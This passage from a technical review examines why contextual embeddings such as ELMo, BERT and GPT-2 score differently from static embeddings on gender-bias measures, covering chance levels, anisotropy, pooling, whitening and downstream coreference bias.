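This formula gives a chance level of 0.046 for word2vec's 300 dimensions and 0.025 for ELMo's 1,024. The actual scores were 0.08 for word2vec and 0.03 for ELMo.

Chance does not explain the gap between the two scores. The squares of random overlap and real association add up to the square of the score, so the part of word2vec's score beyond chance is about √(0.08² − 0.046²), or 0.065. For ELMo it is √(0.03² − 0.025²), or 0.017, which still leaves a gap of about 0.05.

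But ELMo's score is close to the chance level, the lowest score the measure would normally give. Basta and colleagues reported it to only two decimal places, which makes it hard to interpret because rounding matters so close to chance. If the exact score was 0.025, nothing is left after removing chance, but if it was 0.035, about 0.025 is left. Basta's thesis reports a score of 0.021 for ELMo on medical texts, which is below the chance level.

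The formula assumes that vectors spread evenly in all directions. Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, as if they had fewer dimensions, and this raises the chance level. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) compared 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models. In word2vec, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.074, which evenly spread vectors would have in about 180 dimensions. The chance level would then be 0.059 instead of 0.046, so word2vec's 0.08 is also closer to chance than the formula implies.

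Measuring the chance level in each embedding would be safer. To do this, a researcher could build directions from random word pairs instead of gendered ones, then compute the average absolute cosine of the same professions with those directions.

### How crowding changes direct bias

Anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone, can lower a score below the chance level. Suppose every vector *v* has length 1 and is the sum of a part *m* that all words share and a part *u* specific to its word, at right angles to *m*. If the *u* parts of different words are unrelated, the average cosine between two random words, *a*, equals the squared length of *m*, so the squared length of *u* is 1 − *a*.

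The shared part mostly cancels out of the gender direction *g*. If *g* is at right angles to *m*, then

$$\cos(v, g) = u \cdot g = \sqrt{1 - a}\,\cos(u, g)$$

The table shows what happens to a score of 0.08 as the crowding increases:

| Average cosine of random words (*a*) | Factor √(1 − *a*) | Direct bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.051 |
| 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.008 |

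The word-specific part of each vector leans towards one gender by the same amount in every row. The effect resembles dilution by context, but the extra length comes from a component that all words share rather than from the sentence.

Ethayarajh found an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in its last layer, so crowding could hide nearly all of a stereotype there. In ELMo, the average cosine would have to reach 0.86 for crowding alone to lower the bias score from 0.08 to 0.03, which is slightly more than the 0.82 that Ono and colleagues measured in BERT's last layer.

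Basta's comparison of layers, which counts against dilution in ELMo, also suggests that crowding is not the main cause of the low score. Ethayarajh found no crowding in ELMo's input layer, but adding that layer barely changed direct bias in Basta's comparison.

Crowding can also raise direct bias. If *g* is not at right angles to *m*, every word's cosine with *g* shifts by the same amount, √*a* times the cosine between *m* and *g*. With *a* = 0.6 and a cosine of 0.2 between *m* and *g*, direct bias would be about 0.15 even if no occupation leaned towards either gender.

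Word frequency could cause such an overlap. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) reports that the top two principal components of BERT's vectors largely reflect how common a word is. "He" is more common than "she" in much text, so the difference between their vectors may partly reflect frequency as well as gender.

### A few dominant directions

Crowding should affect the association test less. The test subtracts one average cosine from another, so adding the same amount to every cosine has no effect, and shrinking every cosine by the same factor leaves the effect size unchanged. GPT-2 still has very low effect sizes, so a part of the vectors that all words share equally can't fully explain them.

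Another likely cause is that a few directions contain most of the variation between GPT-2's vectors. *LASeR* reports that the ten leading components account for 17–24% of the variation in BERT but up to 97% in GPT-2, most of it in the first component. Differences between cosines then mainly reflect where words lie along these few directions, whatever the directions represent. Timkey and van Schijndel found that deleting five dimensions made GPT-2's self-similarity consistently high, which points to the same problem.

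An invented example shows how this can reverse an association. Let each word have three numbers. The first is 20 for every word, the second reflects word frequency, and the third reflects pleasantness:

- "violin" is (20, 3, 1)
- "love" is (20, −1, 1)
- "hatred" is (20, 1, −1)

"Violin" and "love" are both pleasant, but "violin" is closer to "hatred" in frequency. Suppose that across the vocabulary the second and third numbers are uncorrelated and average zero, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 respectively.

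| Vectors | Cosine of "violin" with "love" | Cosine of "violin" with "hatred" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Without the shared first number | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| With the second number also divided by 3 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

Removing the shared number spreads out the cosines, but "violin" is still closer to "hatred". Its association with pleasant words appears only once frequency no longer outweighs everything else, so subtracting the average vector, a common remedy for crowding, may not be enough.

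### Flowers, insects and weapons

Besides flowers and insects, the original association test had a second positive control, which paired musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones. Toney and Caliskan (2021) found in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* that such associations for non-social words were widely shared in seven languages and over 200 years. An embedding of ordinary text should therefore contain them.

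Guo and Caliskan ran both controls on four contextual models. Here are their average effect sizes over random Reddit contexts, next to those for the static embedding GloVe:

| Association | GloVe | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
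| Male names career, female names family | 1.81 | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

GPT-2 fails both controls, and on the second, weapons score as more pleasant than musical instruments. Its low gender score therefore can't show that it has little gender bias.

Among the other models, ELMo does about as well as GloVe on the controls but scores lower on gender, which is harder to blame on the measure. The gap is wider for GPT, which passes both controls but scores only 0.19 on gender. The measure could still be at fault, because the controls use common nouns while the gender test uses first names, and it could work on common nouns but not on names. ELMo's success on the association test is also weak evidence about its direct bias, because crowding can shrink direct bias without changing the test's effect size.

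Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, repeated Guo and Caliskan's test and got similar results. They also applied it to two newer models, OPT and BLOOM. The only non-significant results were for gender bias in BLOOM. BLOOM's score for flowers and insects was within 0.1 of zero, so the test barely worked on that model, and its gender results are weak evidence of low bias.

The controls can recover in a larger version of the same model. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, placed each word in the sentence "This is …" and compared the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, which learned from the same collection of web pages:

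| | Smallest GPT-2 | Largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosines between the word groups | 0.97–0.99 | 0.18–0.49 |
| Flowers and insects | 0.42 | 1.65 |
| Instruments and weapons | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Gender and career | 0.08 | 1.17 |

The effect sizes for the gender stereotype and the two harmless associations were all significant in the largest version, whose vectors were less crowded, but none was significant in the smallest. This is consistent with the measure working poorly on the smallest version, although the largest has about twelve times as many parameters and may also have learned the associations better.

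Crowding also differs greatly between recent models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is the most anisotropic of six large models, about 60 times more so than the second. Comparing raw bias scores between such models would be risky.

A low score can also come from a programming error. Tan and Celis found that only 3% of the gender tests were significant for ELMo, but they had reused code by May and colleagues that retrieved ELMo's vectors for characters instead of words. Husse and Spitz traced the error to this code after getting substantially different results. With the error fixed, ELMo had the largest number of significant results in the test with sentence vectors, and GPT-2 had the smallest. This largely removes the contradiction with Guo and Caliskan's ranking.

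### What the size of a score means

Even when the association test works, its effect sizes do not measure how far apart the vectors are. Wolfe and colleagues found that mathematics words in GloVe had an average cosine of 0.10 with male words and 0.09 with female words, while arts words averaged 0.23 and 0.24. These differences of 0.01 produced a large effect size of 1.05 because the associations of individual words also varied little.

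The effect of 1.81 for gender and career also came mostly from the female names. They had an average cosine of 0.23 with family words and 0.09 with career words, while male names averaged 0.16 with family words and 0.18 with career words.

Direct bias depends on the size of the underlying differences, but it also changes with the number of dimensions and how closely the vectors crowd together. In 2021, Schröder and colleagues criticised the association test for lacking "magnitude-comparability", meaning that the sizes of its scores can't be compared across settings. They proposed a modified measure called SAME.

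Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, discuss that criticism and add another. The association test averages each target word's cosine similarities with the attribute words, then treats the average as a single data point. These averages vary less than the individual cosine similarities, so dividing by the standard deviation of the averages can make a small difference look large.

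They illustrate this with random cosines for 16 words, drawn with no true difference between the groups. They deliberately chose an unusual sample, with an effect size of 1.27 and a p-value of 0.0086. When they compared the individual cosines instead, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups was 0.005 to 0.061 for one set of attributes, and the difference was not significant for the other.

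Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also report that about 38% of their simulated samples without bias had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. That figure would make many published results meaningless, but it is hard to reconcile with the formula. With eight words in each group and no real difference, effect sizes have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so only about 1% of samples should be that extreme. The p-value of 0.0086 in their own example is consistent with this. GloVe's 1.81 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

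Their point about small differences still holds, as does their objection that many studies lack control words. They compared stereotyped words with neutral words and with words about people in general, using three static embeddings. For gender, words that fit the stereotype and words that contradicted it were usually about equally close to the gendered words, and in the Google News embedding both were closer than the neutral words. A high cosine may therefore mean only that both words concern people. Exaggerated static scores, as well as understated contextual ones, could explain part of the gap between static and contextual embeddings.

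### Scores after correction

If poor measurement lowers the scores of contextual embeddings, correcting the vectors should raise them. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) removed structure unrelated to meaning from GPT-2's vectors. Eight of the ten original association tests then showed more stereotypical bias. The corrected vectors also scored 0.50 on SimLex-999, a benchmark of human similarity ratings, where the previous best for GPT-2 was 0.45. This improvement makes it more plausible that the correction revealed existing associations rather than creating them.

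Ono and colleagues applied a correction called ZCA whitening to static and contextual models alike. They first used up to 100,000 vectors from each model to calculate the average vector, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how much the vectors vary in each direction. They then transformed each test word's vector *x*:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Subtracting μ removes the shared part. The matrix Σ<sup>−1/2</sup> shrinks directions with a lot of variation, as the division by 3 did in the invented example, and stretches those with little. ZCA changes the vectors less than any other transformation that equalises the variation in this way.

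After whitening, the average cosine between random vectors fell from 0.997 to 0.001 in GPT-2 and from 0.821 to 0.002 in BERT. GPT-2's correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353, another similarity benchmark, rose from 0.263 to 0.620. Word2vec had little crowding to remove, and its correlation fell slightly, from 0.686 to 0.661.

Ono and colleagues ran the ten association tests on all seven models before and after whitening. These are some of the effect sizes:

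| Model | Association | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mathematics male, arts female | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 | Science male, arts female | −0.54 | 0.81 |
| BERT | Science male, arts female | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| word2vec | Male names career, female names family | 1.89 | 1.81 |
| GloVe | Male names career, female names family | 1.72 | 1.63 |
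| GloVe | European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 0.95 | 0.24 |

After whitening, GPT-2 passes the control with instruments and weapons, and both of its gender associations change direction to match the stereotype, although neither is significant. For science and arts, BERT shows a significant bias and word2vec no longer does, which reverses the usual ranking of contextual and static embeddings.

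Whitening did not consistently raise contextual scores. Of the 70 results, 10 became significant, 12 stopped being significant and 48 did not change in significance. Eight of the 12 came from tests of racial bias, and BERT lost its significant result in all three of these tests. Models with more crowded vectors did not always have more changes. RoBERTa, with an average cosine of 0.954, had one change, while word2vec, with an average of 0.059, had three.

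Some of the changes may be errors that whitening introduced. In a version of RoBERTa trained to spread its vectors more evenly, whitening lowered the effect size for the instruments and weapons control from 1.47 to 0.15, so a control that had worked now failed. Whitening stretches every weak direction, which can amplify noise as well as meaning. Ono and colleagues used only one reference collection and one setting for the weakest directions. They recommend reporting scores from before and after whitening.

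A different approach is to leave the vectors alone and replace the cosine. Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing in context*, used similarity ratings that 67 people had given to pairs of professions. They trained a program to weight and combine the numbers in each vector so that the resulting cosines matched these ratings, then tested it on pairs it had not seen. The table shows the correlations with the human ratings:

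| Vectors | Ordinary cosine | Learned measure |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.566 | 0.635 |
| GPT-2 | 0.542 | 0.651 |
| BERT, profession on its own | 0.193 | 0.501 |
| BERT, profession after words such as "legal" | 0.073 | 0.601 |

With the ordinary cosine, BERT's vectors for professions in context seem to contain almost no information about which professions people consider similar. They match people's judgments nearly as well as word2vec's when compared with the learned measure, so the ordinary cosine detected little of the information they contained. However, the measure was learned from other pairs of the same 28 professions, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new words. GPT-2's vectors did almost as well as word2vec's even with the ordinary cosine, so heavy crowding does not make the cosine useless for every set of words.

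These ratings concern similarity, not gender, and neither Apallius de Vos and colleagues nor Ono and colleagues tested ELMo. The evidence that the measure works badly is therefore strongest for the smallest GPT-2, which fails the controls and improves after correction. For ELMo, the evidence is mainly a direct bias score too close to chance to show how strong the stereotype is.

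## Does the bias return when a word's contexts are averaged?

If context only dilutes a stable association, averaging a word's vectors over many sentences should bring its bias score back up to the static level. The content that each sentence adds mostly cancels out in the average, leaving the part that is the same across sentences. This averaging, which researchers call pooling, turns a contextual embedding into a static one, with a single vector for each word.

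The invented vector for "nurse" from earlier sections, (0.6, 0.8), shows what pooling would do in different cases. Here each vector has a third number for content unrelated to gender, and "nurse" appears in two sentences:

| Case | Vectors in the two sentences | Average absolute cosine per sentence | Absolute cosine after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence adds unrelated content | (0.6, 0.8, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, −1) | 0.42 | 0.60 |
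| All words share a large component | (0.6, 0.8, 2) twice | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| The lean appears in one sentence only | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| The model learned a weaker lean | (0.3, 0.95, 0) twice | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The lean reverses | (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |

Only dilution makes the pooled score much higher than the average of the per-sentence scores. A pooled score that stays low is harder to interpret, because it can result from vectors that lie close together, a bias that appears only in some sentences, or a weaker stereotype. Pooling can also hide bias, as in the last row.

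### Pooled scores for nine models

In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) ran sentences from English Wikipedia through nine versions of five transformers: BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT. For each model, they averaged a word's vectors over the sentences that contained it. If the model split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors first.

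They first checked whether the pooled vectors still represent meaning. On a benchmark of 65 noun pairs, the smaller BERT's correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.52 when the vectors were pooled from 10,000 sentences in total to 0.72 with a million. Word2vec's correlation was 0.68. Some of the rise may come from rare words, since words that appeared in none of the sampled sentences got vectors computed from the word alone. Still, the improvement suggests that sentence-specific content had been obscuring the words' meanings, and such content could obscure their gender associations in the same way.

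Bommasani and colleagues then measured gender, racial and religious bias for all 3,542 valid combinations of model, layer, type of bias, measure and word list. They used 20 sentences per word, and results were fairly stable when they used 50 or 100 instead. If the sentences are unrelated, averaging over 20 removes 95% of the squared length of the context part, so little dilution should remain.

The table gives their gender scores for professions on three measures, using a layer a quarter of the way up each model. The cosine gap is the absolute difference between a profession's cosines with the average male word and the average female word. The average cosine, adapted from Manzini and colleagues, is a profession's mean cosine with all the gendered words.

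| Embedding | Direct bias | Cosine gap | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (static) | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.24 |
| GloVe (static) | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.20 |
| BERT, smaller | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.32 |
| BERT, larger | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.85 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, smaller | 0.493 | 0.018 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, larger | 0.687 | 0.014 | 0.85 |
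| XLNet, smaller | 0.084 | 0.061 | 0.34 |
| XLNet, larger | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.38 |
| DistilBERT | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.32 |

Pooled BERT scores no lower on direct bias than the static embeddings. Its two versions score 0.074 and 0.052, between word2vec at 0.050 and GloVe at 0.080. Allowing for the number of dimensions strengthens this result, because chance alone would give about 0.046 in the 300 dimensions of the static embeddings but only 0.029 and 0.025 in the 768 and 1,024 dimensions of the two BERT models.

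RoBERTa's bias scores are slightly lower than word2vec's, and GPT-2's are several times higher than GloVe's. GPT-2's scores are probably high because its embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that they share a common component. Averaging a word's contexts does not remove this component because it is present in every sentence.

The result for BERT is less clear with other words. When Bommasani and colleagues replaced the professions with adjectives, the larger BERT scored 0.039, below both word2vec (0.048) and GloVe (0.095). The profession list also includes words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress", "nun" and "businessman", so part of every score in the table reflects those definitions rather than bias.

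The study does not include ELMo or report scores for the same models without pooling. The table therefore shows that pooled BERT scores about as high as static embeddings on direct bias, but not that pooling raised BERT's score.

### A doubtful gender direction

Bommasani and colleagues warn that direct bias may be unreliable here, because the first principal component explains less than 35% of the variance for most of the pooled embeddings. A direction that explains so little of the difference between paired words may not represent gender well.

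The word2vec score is also a reason for caution. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported 0.08 for the Google News embedding, but the same embedding scores only 0.050 here, possibly because the two studies used somewhat different profession lists.

Another possible reason is the way the gender direction was calculated. The formula in the 2020 paper applies principal component analysis to the differences between paired words, such as "he" minus "she". Standard software for this analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs, which would remove the average difference between male and female words that a gender direction should capture.

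In the first section's invented example, the differences between the paired words are (1.0, 0.2) and (1.0, −0.2). Subtracting their average, (1.0, 0), leaves only (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). The leading component is then the second axis, which has nothing to do with gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this problem by using each word's offset from the midpoint of its pair, because these offsets already average to zero.

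If Bommasani and colleagues' program subtracted the average, that would help explain both the low share of variance and word2vec's low score. The direct bias column would then provide little evidence about gender in any of the models.

### Why the measures disagree

The cosine gap, which does not require principal component analysis, gives a different result. The gaps are 0.031 and 0.046 for pooled BERT, compared with about 0.075 for both static embeddings. By this measure, BERT's bias does not return to the static level.

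The measures also rank the models in nearly opposite orders. RoBERTa and GPT-2 have the highest average cosines and the smallest cosine gaps, so they are the most biased models on the first measure and the least biased on the second.

Bommasani and Liang found the reason in the formula for the average cosine. For the word "scientist", the formula adds the cosine with "man" to the cosine with "woman", whereas a measure of bias should subtract one from the other. A word whose cosine is 0.8 with both would get a high score even though it is no closer to one than to the other.

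The average cosine therefore measures crowding more than bias. Crowding also shrinks the cosine gap, because less of each vector differs between words. This is why the same models have the highest average cosines and the smallest gaps.

Crowding probably doesn't fully explain BERT's small cosine gap, though. The smaller BERT's average cosine is 0.32, only slightly higher than word2vec's 0.24. As a rough estimate, this extra crowding should reduce the gap by about a tenth, but the smaller BERT's gap is less than half as large as word2vec's.

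The measures also disagree about how bias changes across layers. In the smaller BERT, the average cosine rises steadily up to the second-to-last layer, while the cosine gap stays mostly the same. A third measure, based on the distance between vectors, is highest near the bottom and top of the model. The scores in the table come from a fairly low layer, where vectors depend less on context, so these scores provide little information about the upper layers.

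Training data cannot explain all of the differences either. The two versions of BERT learned from the same text, yet their direct bias scores differ by 0.022, not much less than the 0.030 between word2vec and GloVe.

### Testing the measures themselves

Bommasani and Liang proposed eight tests for bias measures, based on how social scientists check measures of things they cannot observe directly. One test is whether a measure predicts related facts, and another is whether its results stay similar after small changes, such as using a shorter word list.

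Bommasani and Liang compared the gender scores that different bias measures gave 104 professions in word2vec with American labour statistics for 2010. The correlation was 0.63 for the cosine gap and 0.51 for the association test, but only 0.19 for the average cosine and 0.05 for direct bias. They note that the weakly correlated measures all use principal component analysis. Their own measure had a correlation of 0.42, lower than three of the older ones. It did best in a second test, which followed changes in employment over the twentieth century, with a correlation of 0.83.

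Debiasing can also improve one measure of bias while worsening another. In one debiased version of GloVe, the score its designers had targeted fell from 0.191 to 0.083, but Bommasani and Liang's score rose from 0.009 to 0.016.

The researchers used two versions of their measure for contextual models. One pools the vectors, then calculates the shares of a profession's association that are with women and with men. The other is the probe they trained on labels from human readers, which linked "librarian" mostly to men. They warn that pooling may distort associations in the original vectors.

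Here are their scores for English Wikipedia text and BERT's last layer, next to those for the static embeddings. Positive scores mean an association with women, and 0.5 would mean that the whole association is with women:

| Word | word2vec | GloVe | Pooled BERT | BERT probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| dancer | 0.078 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.090 |
| librarian | 0.177 | 0.124 | −0.003 | −0.333 |
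| carpenter | −0.128 | −0.050 | −0.020 | −0.384 |
| pilot | −0.099 | −0.072 | −0.022 | −0.330 |
| soldier | −0.041 | −0.065 | −0.025 | −0.389 |
| businesswoman | 0.174 | 0.385 | 0.058 | 0.500 |
| businessman | −0.173 | −0.145 | −0.056 | −0.232 |

Pooled BERT has a smaller score than either static embedding for every word, including "businesswoman" and "businessman", which are gendered by definition and can serve as a positive control. BERT certainly represents a businesswoman as a woman, so a score of 0.058 must understate the association.

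Crowding can cause this. Suppose a word has a cosine of 0.3 with female words and 0.2 with male words. The female words' share of the total is 60%, which gives a score of 0.1. If crowding adds 0.5 to both cosines, the share falls to 53% and the score to 0.033, even though the difference between the cosines hasn't changed.

Dividing the stereotype scores by the control scores accounts for this. For the six professions that are not gendered by definition, the average absolute score is 0.107 in word2vec, 0.085 in GloVe and 0.029 in pooled BERT. For the two control words, which are gendered by definition, the averages are 0.174, 0.265 and 0.057. The stereotypes are therefore 62% as strong as the control in word2vec, 32% in GloVe and 50% in pooled BERT. By this measure, pooled BERT's stereotypes fall between those of the two static embeddings.

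This is better evidence than the direct bias scores are that BERT still has the stereotype at about its usual strength, but it comes from only eight words. The probe's scores are harder to compare with the others because the probe partly detects the gender of particular people in the Wikipedia passages.

Bommasani and Liang also applied the probe to GPT-2 and compared the results with its training text. They report that GPT-2's vectors amplified the gender associations in that text. Its low score on the association test is therefore unlikely to mean that it learned less of the stereotypes.

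### Where the stereotype enters the model

If the fixed vectors that ELMo and BERT start from already contain a stereotype, averaging a word's embeddings across contexts should recover it, because the stereotype is part of what stays the same.

In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this by removing a gender direction from different layers. They measured bias with natural language inference, a task in which a system decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel", so the right answer is "neutral". They generated more than two million such pairs from 164 occupations and recorded the average probability the system gave to "neutral", which should be 1.

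| Embedding | Where they removed the direction | Before | After removing gender | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | The only layer | 0.387 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
| ELMo | Static layer | 0.417 | 0.488 | 0.414 |
| ELMo | All three layers | 0.417 | 0.423 | 0.428 |
| BERT | Static layer, only when testing | 0.421 | 0.396 | 0.398 |
| BERT | Static layer, in training and testing | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.338 |

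Before Dev and colleagues removed the gender direction, the three embeddings scored about the same, so the contextual ones did not appear much less biased. In ELMo, removing the direction from the static layer clearly helped, but removing a gender direction from all three layers worked no better than removing a random one. BERT improved only when they also removed the direction during training for the task. They did not try removing it from all of BERT's layers.

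Removing gender from all three of ELMo's layers did less to reduce the stereotype than removing it from the static layer alone, probably because of the order of the steps. When Dev and colleagues changed only the static layer, ELMo computed its upper layers from the altered vectors. When they changed all three, ELMo had already computed the upper layers from the original vectors, and the stereotype could have spread into other directions by then.

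Klein and colleagues found that the vectors of their Dutch BERT encode gender in more than one number. A classifier that used only the most informative of the 768 numbers identified gender with over 77% accuracy, and one that used the other 767 was still over 92% accurate. Removing one direction can therefore leave plenty of gender information behind.

The experiment by Dev and colleagues suggests that much of the gender stereotype in ELMo and BERT enters through the static layer, but it doesn't show that the stereotype stays there. Removing a bias direction from the static layer failed for other kinds of bias. When the direction was nationality, ELMo's average probability of "neutral" fell from 0.698 to 0.624. Dev and colleagues suggest that the upper layers may reintroduce such bias from the context.

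In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) got better results by changing every layer. They trained models further so that the vectors of stereotyped words no longer overlapped with pooled vectors of gendered words. On a similar inference test with BERT, the average probability of "neutral" rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, compared with 85.5% for the method by Dev and colleagues. But the same training with randomly chosen words reached 85.8%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on gender.

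Other studies point to different layers, depending on what they looked for. *BiasEdit* (2025) traces stereotyped sentences through a version of GPT-2 and finds that bias is most closely tied to processing in the lower layers. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) finds that gender information in BERT, RoBERTa and a newer model instead weakens through the early layers and is strongest in the last. That study used description length, the measure of how easily a probe can learn labels, on almost 400,000 biographies.

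Both findings can be true. A biography can reveal its subject's gender in many ways, and a model may combine these clues in its upper layers. That is different from a stereotype about the word "nurse", which can be present before the model has processed any context.

### Averaging over different meanings

Pooling also mixes a word's meanings. "Nurse" can be a noun for a person or a verb, as in "to nurse a drink", and the two may have different gender associations.

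In *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) tested two static embeddings, LMMS and ARES, that have a separate vector for each meaning of a word. Averaging each word's vectors into one reduced the association test's effect size for linking science with men and art with women from 1.66 to 1.38 in LMMS and from 1.44 to 0.92 in ARES.

The effect size for flowers and insects, a harmless control, also fell, from 2.00 to 1.63 in LMMS, so the drop does not show that averaging hides stereotypes in particular. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because Zhou and colleagues scored separate meanings by the highest cosine between any meaning of one word and any meaning of the other. The averaged vectors scored higher on another test of gender bias, which compares embeddings with associations that people gave.

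Zhou and colleagues also compared the noun and verb meanings of six words, such as "engineer" and "judge". In LMMS, the bias score was 0.39 for the nouns, 0.26 for the verbs and 0.34 for the averaged vectors. The nouns were more biased in ARES too. But in the smaller BERT, which they tested with the probabilities of whole sentences, the verbs scored slightly higher than the nouns, at 12.9 compared with 10.4.

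This problem should be small for most professions because their names are nearly always used as nouns. It matters more for words like "guide" and "judge", which are also verbs, and a study could avoid it by pooling only the noun uses.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares static, pooled and per-sentence scores from the same text and word list. Basta and colleagues measured ELMo sentence by sentence, and Bommasani and colleagues measured other models only after pooling. Both compared their results with static embeddings trained on different text.

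For a direct test, researchers would train word2vec on ELMo's training text. They would then calculate ELMo's direct bias for the same professions in the same sentences, using both individual vectors and averages over more and more sentences. They would have to keep the gender direction and the layer fixed, because changing either could change the score.

Dilution makes a specific prediction for this test. Averaging over *n* unrelated sentences divides *k*, the ratio of the context part to the stable part in squared length, by *n*. If dilution alone had reduced a score of 0.08 to ELMo's 0.03, *k* would be about 6.1, and the score should recover like this:

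| Sentences averaged | Predicted direct bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 0.078 |

The test would also need directions built from random word pairs, to measure the chance level, and control words such as "businesswoman". If ELMo's score rose along this curve, dilution would be the main reason for the low 2019 result. If the scores for professions and control words both stayed low, the measure would be flawed. If the control words scored as high as in word2vec while the professions stayed low, ELMo would either have learned a weaker stereotype or show the stereotype only in some sentences. Variation in each profession's position along the gender direction could reveal the second case.

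## Do embedding scores predict bias in systems trained on top of them?

ELMo scored lower than static embeddings on direct bias, but a system that used ELMo was not consistently fairer than one that used only GloVe. Zhao and colleagues compared the two systems on coreference resolution, the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. They used WinoBias, a set of test sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. The anti-stereotyped version replaces "he" with "she".

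A system that ignores stereotypes would do equally well on both versions, so the gap between the scores measures bias. In some sentences, grammar also helps show who the pronoun refers to. For example, in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" can't refer to the secretary.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

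| Sentences | Embeddings | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without grammatical cues | GloVe | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Without grammatical cues | GloVe and ELMo | 79.1 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| With grammatical cues | GloVe | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |
| With grammatical cues | GloVe and ELMo | 93.0 | 85.9 | 7.1 |

The system with ELMo had a slightly larger gap on sentences where only meaning could determine the answer, and about half the gap on sentences where grammar helped. ELMo probably reduced the system's reliance on stereotypes in the second group by making it better at using grammar.

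The gap with ELMo is nearly 30 points, only 3 points larger than the gap with GloVe, but Zhao and colleagues describe it in their introduction as "nearly 30% higher than a similar system based on GloVe". They tested whether each gap was significant, but not whether the two gaps differed significantly.

The comparison can't isolate ELMo's effect because the systems also differ in other ways. The designers changed how the system links words between the 2017 GloVe version and the 2018 ELMo version. The ELMo version also still receives GloVe vectors, so some of its bias may come from GloVe. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to expect that a lower embedding score makes a system fairer in every respect.

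### Closing the gap without changing the embedding

Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap with data augmentation, retraining the coreference system on its original training text plus a gender-swapped copy. With ELMo, the gap fell from 29.6 points to 1.0 without grammatical cues and from 7.1 to 1.2 with them. The score on ordinary text fell by only 1.7 points.

On sentences without grammatical cues, the score for stereotyped sentences fell from 79.1 to 65.9, while the score for anti-stereotyped ones rose from 49.5 to 64.9. The system had stopped relying on the stereotype, but its average score rose by only about one point, so it was not much better at interpreting the sentences.

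Their other remedy, which requires no retraining, was to swap the gendered words in each test sentence, compute ELMo's vectors for both versions and give the system the average. Two variants of this method left gaps of 14.3 and 11.1 points on sentences without grammatical cues, and less than 2 points on sentences with them.

A stereotyped sentence and its counterpart have the same averaged ELMo vectors, so the gap should be zero if those vectors were the system's only input. The remaining 11 to 14 points must come mainly from other inputs that still distinguish "he" from "she", such as the GloVe vectors.

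Data augmentation changes the text that the coreference system learns from, but not the text that ELMo learned from. The same embedding can therefore support a system with a gap of almost 30 points or one with hardly any. This is possible because a system trained on vectors learns how much weight to give each number in them. Suppose that a system multiplies the gender component of "nurse", which was 0.6 in the first section's invented example, by a learned weight:

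| Gender component of "nurse" | Learned weight | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

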